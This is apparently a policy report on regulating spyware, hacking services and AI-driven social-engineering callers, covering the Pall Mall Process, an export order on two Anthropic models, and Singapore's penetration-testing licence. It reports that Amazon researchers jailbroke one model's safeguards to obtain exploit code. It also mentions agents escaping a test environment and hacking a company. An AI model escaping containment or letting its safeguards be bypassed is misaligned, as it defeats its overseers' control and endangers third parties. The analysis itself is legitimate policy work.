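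The United States has since relaxed some of its measures. In August 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement lifted a stop-work order on a $2 million contract with Paragon, another Israeli-founded spyware company. That autumn NSO confirmed that American investors had bought control of it. On 30 December the Treasury removed three people connected with Intellexa from its sanctions list. A Treasury official said they had asked for reconsideration and shown steps to separate themselves from the company. If so, the sanctions may have worked on these three, since one purpose of sanctions is to make people leave. In July 2026 the United States also eased its export rules for the United Arab Emirates. That is harder to defend on such grounds, since activists had accused the Emirates a decade earlier of using spyware against a prominent dissident.

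### Lawsuits against NSO

WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 of its users. The court found NSO liable in December 2024, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. In October 2025 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp's users. *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025) reports that she also ruled the punitive award excessive. She limited it to nine times the compensation, which reduced the total to about $4.4 million, or about $3,100 for each user attacked. A company that sells to governments could treat that as a business expense, so the order to stop is probably more important than the damages.

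Enforcing that order has proved difficult. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Judge Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for new attacks. Its only witness, Andrew Blaich, an investigator at WhatsApp's parent company, Meta, had found 23 new accounts with technical features that Meta associated with NSO's testing. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how he had found them, because doing so could help spyware companies avoid detection. The judge refused the request in October for lack of "clear and convincing evidence" and said WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*).

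Natalia Krapiva of the digital-rights group Access Now replied that demanding such disclosures would give the spyware industry impunity. Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 because it feared exposing security information. But a court cannot punish a company on evidence it cannot test. Showing detection methods only to the judge and a few experts bound to secrecy might meet both concerns, although a platform would still have to trust everyone who saw them.

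People whose phones were attacked have had less success than the platform. On 30 September 2026 a federal court in California dismissed, for the second time, a suit against NSO by journalists and other staff of El Faro, a Central American news organisation. An appeals court had overturned the first dismissal. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the journalists, announced in *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group* that they would appeal.

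### The Pall Mall Process and its code for states

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 to bring together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners to address the hacking trade. It covers "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", a term that includes spyware, software flaws sold for attacks, and hackers for hire. The term is broader than the Wassenaar entries because it includes services as well as software. It excludes tools that governments develop for themselves.

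Participants agreed on a voluntary code for states at a conference in Paris in April 2025. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) arranges the commitments under four pillars:

- **Accountability:** States apply export controls and take into account the risk of internal repression. A licence should name a specific user and a defined lawful purpose. States also consider excluding irresponsible vendors from government contracts, and imposing costs on them through prosecution or financial and travel restrictions.
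- **Precision:** Governments limit their own use to what is necessary for lawful purposes. They also define what counts as legitimate use in cybersecurity, such as penetration testing.
- **Oversight:** Officials record who authorised each use, and a court or another independent body can review it.
- **Transparency:** Governments share what they know about the market and consider requiring their vendors to vet customers.

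Much of the wording is weak. More than a dozen of the listed practices begin with "exploring", so a government could satisfy them by discussing a measure without adopting it. The provision on licences is firmer. Like the written scope of a penetration test, it ties permission to a user and a purpose. In March 2026 SIPRI published Brockmann's *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* to help the code's supporters put these parts into practice.

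The code names penetration testing as a potentially legitimate use partly because the security industry took part in the drafting. This wording avoids the worst mistake of the 2013 definition. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, whose Hacking Policy Council represents security companies and researchers, welcomed the wording but worried that a passage on controls for researchers who work for governments could lead to restrictive licensing. The centre also pointed out that the code does not forbid governments to buy high-risk spyware. Each government therefore decides for itself whether to make the most dangerous purchases.

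Twenty-one countries signed at the conference, and the number later rose to 27. They included Hungary, which had its own spyware scandal. Israel and India, where important vendors are based, had not joined by July 2026, and neither had Spain.

### The guidelines for industry

The state code could not settle how companies should behave, and most of the companies taking part were not the ones causing concern. The Record's *As spyware market continues to expand* names NCC Group, YesWeHack and Thales as participants and notes that none markets the kind of intrusion service used to repress people abroad. NSO's engagement was still at an early stage in April 2025. Alexandra Paulus, of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, doubted that the same rules could suit both spyware vendors and exploit brokers. She also wondered whether separating responsible from irresponsible companies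 might drive some of them underground.

Britain and France consulted on industry practice from 20 November to 22 December 2025. They received 68 responses, 27 of them from private industry, including companies in the United States, Europe and the Middle East. Panagiotopoulos, who saw a summary, reports that respondents stressed customer vetting, checks on suppliers, and openness about who ultimately owns a company. They also said that practice varied with a company's size, maturity and commitment.

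Fourteen of the 43 countries represented at the initiative's third conference endorsed the resulting guidelines on 11 November 2026, the second day of the Paris Peace Forum. They included Britain, France, the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan (Martin, 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). At least 13 of the 27 countries that had signed the state code did not endorse the new guidelines.

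The guidelines apply to companies that develop, sell or finance hacking tools and services. Such companies should:

1. comply with export controls and other applicable rules;
2. vet their customers and assess the risk of misuse;
3. build in technical safeguards, including controls on access such as encryption;
4. keep track of who can use the product, and monitor and report abuse;
5. stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk.

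Companies should also "consider" remedies for victims. They face no penalty for ignoring any of this. Governments, which buy the products and license their export, are meant to press them to comply. The French foreign ministry insisted that a voluntary code was not optional, because a government that signs it has given its word. That argument applies only to the 14 governments that signed, since no company did.

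Campaigners wanted more. Access Now had asked for compulsory "kill switches" that would let a vendor disable its product after a sale, more transparency and stricter checks. Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre called for binding conditions on public purchasing, notice to victims and enforceable law. Starks's *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (2026) quotes both groups. It also quotes Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, who thought the final text balanced security and human rights better than earlier drafts, but said that countries still had no clear way to track what each of them was doing. A legal commentary from that September, Amirfar's *Tackling Spyware Abuse* (2026), had also urged states to work toward a binding framework.

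A kill switch would be easier to build into an online service than into software on a customer's own machines, because the vendor can close the account. Monitoring would also be easier. However, a vendor might not use either against a paying customer, and the guidelines leave that decision to the vendor.

### Does the process make spyware normal?

Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a law professor and former UN expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, argues that the Pall Mall Process normalises spyware. She says it has moved governments "from a denialism of use to an embrace of use" and anticipates further use. She finds the state code too vague about what human rights law requires and says that organisers bring in civil society late and unsystematically, although spyware is often used against activists. Critics also fear that a company such as NSO could use the process to repair its reputation.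 Diplomats told Panagiotopoulos that the process would not consult companies under sanctions or facing legal proceedings in participating countries.

Paulus defends the decision by Britain and France to work on a narrow problem with a small group of like-minded states. She says they chose this approach because earlier diplomatic initiatives on cybersecurity had gathered many states and achieved little. She also credits the drafting of the state code with starting debates inside governments that had never discussed their use of these tools.

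Her defence answers the complaint that the process is too small, but not Ní Aoláin's charge, because a small group could agree quickly on the wrong thing. The French ministry's account gives the charge some support, since it said that the guidelines do not question uses that states consider legitimate for national security or against organised crime. But the governments concerned were buying spyware before 2024, and refusing to discuss the purchases would not have ended them. The fair test is whether signatories refuse contracts or export licences that they would otherwise have approved, and no one has yet shown that they do. Paulus warns that without an accountability mechanism the state code is "a mere declaration of intent", and she doubts that governments which regard these tools as important to their security would accept such a mechanism.

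### Few sellers and mostly state buyers

The spyware market is small enough to map. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) traced 435 entities in 42 countries, but only 49 were vendors. The rest were mostly investors, individuals and related companies. SIPRI, which also counted makers of other surveillance tools, found 188 companies in 31 states. Of those companies, 68% are based in states that have promised to use export controls to prevent abuse.

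Spyware vendors sell mostly to governments. A government that dislikes a vendor's conduct can therefore refuse to buy from it, which gives vendors a reason to follow voluntary guidelines. This buying power is the main source of pressure behind the Pall Mall texts, but the texts are limited because the governments writing them want to keep using spyware.

Deceptive agent services are not concentrated in this way, because sellers can build them from common parts and the buyers include ordinary companies and thieves. A testing firm might adopt a code to reassure a client bank, but ATHR's sellers have no government contract to lose. The Pall Mall Process has made the least progress on criminal buyers. Its code for states mentions acting with industry against criminals who obtain hacking tools, but critics say the process does not address the need for binding rules to keep the tools from non-state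 groups.

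## The June 2026 US export order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The FinFisher case showed how slowly governments can enforce export controls. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to take two AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market within hours. Anthropic, an American company, ran both models on servers it controlled, and customers used them over the internet. The order therefore restricted who could use a service, whereas earlier export controls had restricted the shipping of a product. Most deceptive agent services also run online, so the same kind of order could in principle apply to them.

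### From launch to suspension

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model, and offered it only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It made Fable 5 available to everyone, but used separate AI systems, called classifiers, to check users' requests. If a request concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looked like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older and weaker model answered instead.

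According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had already threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to a Mythos model. A source close to Anthropic said that the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had cut off its access without needing the threat.

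On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the Treasury Secretary that users could jailbreak the new models (bypass their safeguards). Amazon's researchers had jailbroken Fable 5, which then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. The White House adviser David Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The source denied that Anthropic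 had refused to fix anything.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026. It required a licence before the company exported Fable 5 or Mythos 5 or gave any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The company later explained that it could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time.

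### The legal authority

The letter cited two powers, which Mayer Brown sets out. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert cited in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, said the department had never used this power before. The second, under the export regulations, lets BIS tell a single company that it needs a licence because there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

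Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect at once, without public consultation, and Anthropic's customers learned of the June order when the models stopped working. In 2015, by contrast, security companies defeated the proposed rule on intrusion software before it applied to anyone.

The order's scope fit the second power poorly. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country, including close allies. Mayer Brown considers a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

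### Weights, access and answers

Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run their own copy. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the weights of a hosted model never leave the company's servers. A control on weights alone would have affected foreign employees who work with them, including some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards, but not ordinary users.

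The order treated use of the model as an export, contrary to BIS's earlier opinions on remote access. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. The bill would probably be unnecessary if BIS already had that authority.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the part of the order that applied inside the United States. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, but someone who sends Fable 5 a question sees the answer, not the weights or the code. The government's best reply is that a rival could train another model on the answers to millions of questions, a process called distillation. The essay responds that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreign national the program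 as a deemed export. This objection is strong, but the risk is more than theoretical, because Anthropic has complained of large-scale distillation by foreign laboratories.

The models' individual answers might be easier to control. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer could count as technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a listed item. Private instructions for writing intrusion software might qualify. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. The controls ended a week later.

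Other governments face the same uncertainty. In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann explains that a model can fall under the international control lists in two ways:

- **As software:** the list describes it, or its developer specially designed or modified it for the development, production or use of a listed item.
- **As technology:** it is "required" for a listed item to reach the performance that makes the item subject to control.

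A general machine-learning algorithm will rarely meet the second test, because it has too many other uses. A model trained for one sensitive task is more likely to qualify, since how developers select and label its training data indicates what they want it to do. The public-domain exemptions apply to models too. Governments also have "catch-all" powers over unlisted items, but Brockmann describes these as covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and military uses in countries under a UN arms embargo.

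These rules would not restrict the export of a general language model that a thief could use to deceive a bank's staff. They would probably not restrict even a voice model trained on recordings of successful scam calls. The training data would make the model's purpose obvious, but the lists have no entry for deceptive agents.

China has proposed the opposite approach to hosted models. Its draft controls of 16 October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would apply to deploying a restricted model overseas but not to access through a programming interface. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) adds that they would not cover websites or mobile apps. A Chinese company could therefore serve a foreign customer from its own computers without a licence,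 but might need one to install the same model on the customer's computers. The draft follows the older understanding of an export as a transfer, and it would not cover most deceptive agent services.

### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Mythos 5 returned first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government knew who would be using it. Access to Mythos 5 now depended mainly on who the customer was, rather than on the user's nationality.

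The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, describes Lutnick's final letter. Anthropic had promised to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The letter did not define a breach and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal. The specific terms of the promises were still secret in mid-July.

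The evidence behind the order is also largely unknown. The 12 June letter named the risk of military-intelligence use but did not explain how the models created it. Public descriptions of Amazon's findings come mostly from the two sides of the dispute. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, including who had carried out the technical evaluations, whether the department had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

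### Whether the order was justified

The government had good reason to act quickly. Only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release to the public. The warning came from a major Anthropic investor that had little to gain from a false alarm about the company's main product. On the afternoon of 12 June, officials could not be sure how much the bypass unlocked. If it unlocked everything, criminals and foreign intelligence services could have used it that night and might have done permanent damage. A suspension could be reversed if the alarm proved false.

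An administration official goes further in Fox Business, claiming that the bypass unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic's tests contradict this. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models the company tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders with the report could repeat the test. The company also says that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

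The tests show that Amazon's results were not unique to Fable 5, but they do not rule out that someone could have done more with the same technique. That uncertainty justified a pause for experts to investigate, but comparing a few models should take less time than the 18 days Fable 5 spent under export controls. Restricting access by nationality is harder to defend, because an American criminal could have kept access under the order while a French hospital's security team lost it.

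James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, argues that the order did little to keep hacking ability from China, which has announced programs with effects similar to those of Mythos. He thinks the main result will be to encourage foreign competitors, since nobody can suddenly ban the use of an openly released model. Lewis goes too far when he says that AI, unlike missiles, offers no real-world examples of the danger. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a closed testing environment and hacked another company.

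The fund, which works on relations between the United States and Europe, is more concerned about allies. In early June the EU had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency. Days later the United States showed that it could withdraw such access without notice. More than 100 American and allied experts signed a letter asking the US government to lift the restrictions. Foreign companies saw an opportunity. Lawfare quotes the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertising a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

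An advertisement is not evidence that customers left American suppliers, and the fund reports that trust between European and American security specialists remained strong. But a European bank choosing a model for its fraud department now has to consider that the US government might cut off access to it. The fund proposes a transatlantic forum to settle such disputes, because it considers the existing export-control regimes, which decide by consensus, too slow for AI.

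### What carries over to deceptive agents

The order showed how quickly a host can stop a service. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide in one evening, and officials did not have to find or arrest any users. If a criminal's AI caller depends on a hosted language model or voice, the company hosting that model or voice can end the calls just as fast.

Switching off a whole model would be a poor way to stop a thief from using it, since security-testing firms may use the same model. Anthropic's treatment of the telecoms company is a better precedent, because it removed one customer and left the others alone. Nationality would not help in choosing whom to remove, since many fraudulent calls could begin and end in the same country.

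The host would first have to recognise the deception. The new classifiers in Fable 5 did not cover fraud, and the romance-baiting experiment showed that filters can miss a scam if they check one message at a time. Anthropic's requirement to keep Fable 5 traffic for 30 days may be more useful, since it lets investigators look for attacks spread over many requests. But for a deceptive agent service, those records would contain the words of the people deceived, including employees who never agreed to the test.

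The larger difficulty is that deception does not require an advanced model. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about hacking, they passed it to a weaker model on the assumption that it could do less harm. That assumption fails for a phone call that asks for a six-digit code. ViKing's publicly accessible components were already good enough to deceive people by phone in 2024. A thief who loses an account with one host can open one with another, or run an open-weight model on a private computer, where no host can cut it off.

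## Singapore's licence for penetration testers, which covers social engineering

Singapore licenses the companies and freelancers who sell penetration tests, whereas export controls restrict hacking software or access to it. Singapore's law counts deceiving an organisation's staff as part of a penetration test, so an honest seller of deceptive agents could need a licence there, although the law dates from 2018.

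As passed by Parliament, Singapore's *Cybersecurity Act 2018* (Government Gazette, 2018) requires a licence to provide penetration testing or to use a security operations centre to monitor a client's systems for attacks. Its Second Schedule defines penetration testing as assessing the cybersecurity of a computer or computer system by looking for vulnerabilities in its defences and compromising them. The last activity it lists as included is "utilising social engineering" to find out how exposed an organisation is to cybersecurity threats. Amendments in force since 31 October 2025 extended the definition to virtual computers but left this clause unchanged (Singapore Statutes Online, *Cybersecurity Act 2018*, 2018).

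A test call that asks a bank employee for a login password easily fits the clause, but one that asks for money may not. The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an act on or through a computer that may endanger the security of that computer or another one. An AI caller that imitates the chief executive and asks the accounts department to wire a payment, as the three men in the $129 million case allegedly did, tests the company's payment procedure without necessarily putting any computer at risk. A vendor could therefore argue that such a test needs no licence.

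A vendor that discards captured passwords could similarly argue that it needs no licence. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), which administers the Act, explained in its *Industry Consultation on the Licensing Framework for Cybersecurity Service Providers* (2022) that scanning a client's systems for flaws needs no licence because the scan does not compromise the client's defences. A tester who records only that an employee typed something has not compromised those defences either. The clause on social engineering probably defeats this argument, since it refers to assessing an organisation and does not mention a break-in. If it does not, the vendors that handle passwords most carefully would, oddly, have the best case for avoiding the licence.

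### How the licence works

A partnership that wants to sell AI test calls to banks in Singapore would apply to the Cybersecurity Services Regulation Office (CSRO), which CSA set up to run the scheme. The office considers whether each partner is "fit and proper" to manage such a firm. It looks at convictions and civil judgments for fraud or dishonesty, bankruptcy, mental disorder and any licence it has revoked. None of these leads to automatic refusal. CSRO's *FAQs* (2022) explain that officials consider how serious an offence was, how long ago it happened and the person's intended role in the firm. A foreign partner must supply a certificate from their home country showing no criminal convictions. The application must also describe the relevant qualifications or experience of a partner or a supervising employee.

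When the scheme opened in April 2022, a two-year licence cost S$1,000 for a business and S$500 for an individual, and CSA halved the fees for the first year because of the pandemic (CSA, 2022). Fees this low would deter few firms. The certification that CSA has since added costs a small firm more than the licence.

GoBusiness' *Penetration Testing Service Licence*, the government's page for applicants, lists freelancers, subcontractors and resellers among those who need a licence, along with the firm that signs the contract. Foreign firms that serve the Singapore market need one too. Employees of a licensed firm do not need their own licence, nor does a company that tests only its own corporate group or a tester who works for free.

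For each job, the firm must record the client's name and address, the name of the person who provided the service, the date and the type of service. It must keep these records for at least three years. CSRO wants the records to allow "accountability and traceability in the event of foul play". CSA accepts ordinary business documents, such as contracts, as records.

Such records would only partly help an investigator following up a complaint about an AI caller. They would show that a bank had hired the firm, but the Act does not require the firm to record the numbers the agent called, the pretexts it used or what happened to the recordings. CSA also asks for the identity card number of the person who provided the service, or the registration number if it was a company. An AI agent has neither, so the firm would presumably enter its own number or name the employee who set up the campaign.

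Anyone who sells or advertises penetration tests without a licence faces a fine of up to S$50,000, up to two years in prison, or both. A licensed firm that breaks a condition can face a penalty of up to S$10,000 for each breach, up to a total of S$50,000. The licensing officer can also suspend the licence for up to six months or revoke it, after giving the firm 14 days to respond. Since October 2025 CSA has had the power to enter and inspect providers and demand their records, according to Rahmat Lim's *Amendments to Cybersecurity Act 2018*, a law firm commentary.

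The Act also penalises unlicensed firms without a prosecution, by barring them from suing clients for their fees. A client who discovers that a firm had no licence can therefore refuse to pay. This gives consultants who invoice after the work a strong reason to get a licence, but it would matter less to a vendor that collects a subscription in advance. The client commits no offence by hiring an unlicensed firm.

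### The changes of February 2026

CSA consulted on changes to the scheme in September and October 2025 and received 17 responses, including ones from Google, Amazon Web Services and the German testing firm Cure53. It announced the results on 25 February 2026 in its *Closing Note to the Consultation on the Licensing Framework* (2026).

Licences now last five years instead of two, and existing holders move to the longer term when they renew. Firms have 30 days instead of 14 to report important changes, such as a new director or a conviction for fraud. By 31 December 2026 every licensed firm must also hold the third tier of the Cyber Trust mark, called Promoter, or an equivalent. The mark certifies that an organisation protects its own systems properly, and it must cover the people, processes and technology behind the licensed service.

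So far, CSA accepts only one equivalent, ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for information security. Respondents had asked it to accept SOC 2 Type II, an audit report common among American technology companies, but CSA replied that such audits vary too much in scope and rigour.

Small firms worried most about the new certificate. Some respondents said that specialist firms and self-employed testers would struggle with the paperwork or fail to get certified in time, and proposed letting them submit a package of existing evidence instead. CSA agreed to study alternatives but kept the deadline, because it thinks every licensee needs a minimum level of security, whatever its size. This reasoning has some merit, since a single freelancer may hold an entire bank's passwords. But a large vendor can spread the cost of certification over thousands of clients, so the rule may shift work from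 individual testers to automated services.

The longer licence also means fewer renewals, which CSA uses to check that licensees remain fit and proper. CSA refused the industry's request for a longer term in 2022 for this reason, but said it might reconsider depending on how well firms complied. The 2026 note justifies the change by the lower administrative burden and gives no figures on compliance. Firms must still report new convictions and bankruptcies, but CSA now depends more on them to do so honestly.

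CSA dropped a further proposal, that licensees obtain a Data Protection Trustmark by the end of 2027, after several respondents objected that penetration testers have little contact with personal data. That may be true of testers who look for flaws in servers, but an AI caller records employees' voices and anything private they mention. Licensees must still comply with Singapore's data protection law, but they will not have to show clients that they do by holding a certificate specifically for personal data.

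### False representations

Condition 3.1(a) of the licence prohibits the firm from making "any false representation in the course of advertising or providing the Service". Condition 3.2 requires the firm to take reasonable steps to ensure that its employees and contractors comply. An AI caller that claims to be from the IT desk makes a false representation in the course of providing the service. Read literally, Condition 3.1(a) prohibits the social engineering that the Act lists as part of a penetration test.

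CSA probably did not mean this. In 2022 it described the conditions on professional conduct as a baseline of protection for consumers, meaning the organisations that buy security services. CSRO's FAQs state the rule more narrowly, saying that employees must not mislead *clients* about their training, skill or qualifications. Neither document discusses pretexts, but it can be inferred that the condition forbids a firm to deceive its client and allows it to deceive the client's staff with the client's authorisation. Any other reading would make it unlawful to provide a service that Parliament chose to license.

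The wording gives a cautious lawyer some reason for doubt, though. The conditions on conflicts of interest and confidentiality expressly mention the customer and 3.1(a) does not, so the drafters could have limited the duty in 3.1(a) to the customer if they had wanted to. Condition 3.1(a) could also apply to statements that the client has no power to authorise, such as an AI agent's claim to work for a real courier company. A regulator could use it to stop testers borrowing other companies' names without banning pretexts altogether.

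CSA reissued the conditions in February 2026 without resolving the problem. Adding "to the Customer" to 3.1(a) would protect honest testers from a literal reading. CSA could then deal with pretexts directly, for example by requiring the client to approve them in writing.

### Self-service agents

Under section 2 of the Act, a company does not provide a cybersecurity service merely by selling programs that protect a user's computer and are "intended to be installed by a user without the assistance of the seller". The 2017 draft in REACH's *Draft Cybersecurity Bill* called these "self-install computer programs". The exclusion suits antivirus software, whose maker has no access to the customer's systems after the sale.

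Many deceptive agent services are also self-service, since a client's administrator can start the calls without speaking to the vendor. But the administrator usually installs nothing, because the agent runs on the vendor's computers. The published guidance does not mention AI callers, so most answers in this table are inferences from the text of the Act and CSA's notes.

| Arrangement | Licence? | Reason |
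|---|---|---|
| A firm's staff plan a campaign for a bank and operate the AI caller | Yes | The firm sells a social engineering test |
| The bank's administrator sets up the campaign on a vendor's website, and the vendor's computers make the calls | Probably | The bank installs nothing, and the vendor's system carries out the deception |
| The bank buys the software, then installs and runs it without help | Probably not | The vendor only supplies a program |
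| The vendor's engineer installs the software, and the bank runs it | Unclear | The exclusion requires installation without the seller's help, but installing a security product is not a licensable service |
| The bank's security department builds its own AI caller | No | The bank sells nothing to anyone else |

CSA would probably require the vendor of a hosted agent to hold a licence. It stated in 2026 that the licence applies to every entity that provides the listed services, "regardless of their business model", and it already requires licences from resellers who leave all the testing to others. The vendor is more involved in the test than such a reseller, because its software chooses the words and its computers make the call. Its one good argument against needing a licence is that the Act treats selling a "cybersecurity solution", which can be a computer service, as a separate activity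 from penetration testing, and the Second Schedule does not include it. The vendor could therefore argue that it sells a solution and that the bank performs the test.

The vendor's position is stronger for installed software. CSA wrote in 2022 that companies need no licence if they merely provide tools for users to install without further help. A strict reader could object that the exclusion concerns programs that protect a computer, whereas an AI caller tests people, but CSA did not distinguish between defensive and offensive tools.

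The licence would then cover vendors that host the agent but not those that sell it as installed software, who would also escape the duty to keep records. Yet hosting is safer, because only a vendor that hosts the agent can monitor customers and close their accounts. Wassenaar's exemption for mass-market software has a similar flaw, because a vendor that screens its customers may lose the exemption.

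### Accreditation and licensing elsewhere

Many countries leave the quality of penetration testing to voluntary schemes. CREST, an international non-profit body, accredits testing companies and certifies individual testers by examination. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre runs CHECK, which approves companies to test government systems and critical infrastructure. A British firm with neither CREST accreditation nor CHECK approval can still lawfully sell tests to a willing bank, but it will lose clients who insist on these credentials.

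Singapore uses accreditation as well as its licence. Owners of critical infrastructure, such as power and banking systems, must have their information technology penetration-tested at least once a year and their industrial systems at least once every two years. They must make sure that outside testing firms have recognised accreditation and that individual testers have certificates, for example from CREST (Lim, Alfred and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). The government evidently does not consider its licence enough proof of skill where a failure would do the most harm.

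Malaysia has licensed the same two services since 26 August 2024, according to MAICSA, the country's institute of company secretaries. The Malaysian law firm HHQ says a provider needs a licence if any of its clients is in Malaysia, but not if all of them are abroad. A company in Kuala Lumpur that has only foreign clients could therefore sell them AI test calls without a licence. Singapore defines its market more broadly. CSRO says it may include any provider with a business presence in Singapore, as well as any with customers there.

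Ghana asks licence applicants to describe their services and the technical processes behind them, according to *Should cybersecurity professionals be licensed?*, a post on the blog of the Black Hat MEA security conference. Regulators who read these descriptions closely could learn how an AI caller handles passwords, which Singapore's application does not appear to cover. However, the post is a weak source for the details of the law, because it groups Singapore with Ghana and Malaysia as countries that license individual professionals, although Singapore does not require a testing firm's employees to be licensed.

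The European Union supervises the most important tests individually. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires selected financial firms to undergo a threat-led penetration test, normally at least once every three years. The testers imitate real attackers' methods on live systems, which can include deceiving staff. Only a small team inside the firm knows about the test, and that team can stop it. The financial regulator must approve the scope beforehand. The testers must have professional insurance, and they must either be accredited or follow a formal code of conduct.

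DORA therefore controls what happens during a test much more closely than Singapore's licence does, but each test also costs far more. A regulator can examine a few dozen large exercises, but it cannot review every campaign by a vendor like Adaptive Security, which offers tens of thousands of calls a day. For routine calls, it could instead approve pretexts and limits in advance and then inspect a sample of recordings.

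### The arrests in Iowa

Licensing and accreditation both concern the tester, but in September 2019 two testers in the United States were jailed because of a dispute over their client's authority to order the test. Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn worked for Coalfire, a security company that Iowa's state court administration had hired to test its security. They entered the Dallas County courthouse after midnight, set off the alarm and waited for the sheriff's deputies. The men showed a letter of authorisation, and state officials confirmed by telephone that they had ordered a test.

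The sheriff arrested them anyway, because the building belonged to the county and the county had not agreed to the test. The court administration later said it had not intended the test to include forced entry. Prosecutors charged the men with burglary, reduced the charge to trespass and dropped the case in January 2020. The men sued, and in January 2026 the county agreed to pay them $600,000.

A licence would have confirmed who the testers were, but it would not have prevented the arrests, because the dispute was about whether the state could permit a break-in at a county building and what the written scope allowed. AI callers could cause the same dispute without a physical break-in. Many companies outsource their help desks. A bank that does so can authorise an attack on its own login system, but the people who answer the phone work for a contractor that may not know about the test. Singapore's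 licence conditions do not expressly require a testing firm to check that its client has authority over the telephone line or the people who answer it.

### Whether licensing improves tests or prevents misuse

CSA's aims for the licence in 2022 were to assure consumers of security and safety, raise the industry's standards and standing, and reduce the advantage providers have over clients who cannot judge their work. The minister responsible, Yaacob Ibrahim, had also told Parliament in 2018 that licensing would reduce the risks that providers themselves pose (OpenGov Asia, 2018). A penetration tester may gain deep access to a client's systems, and a dishonest one could steal from them.

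These aims all mainly protect the client. An employee who receives a deceptive call is not a consumer in this sense, and has no right under the licence conditions to be told afterwards that the call was a test. The duty to act with honesty and integrity might rule out the cruellest pretexts, but, as with the rule on false representations, it is unclear whether this duty applies to the client's staff.

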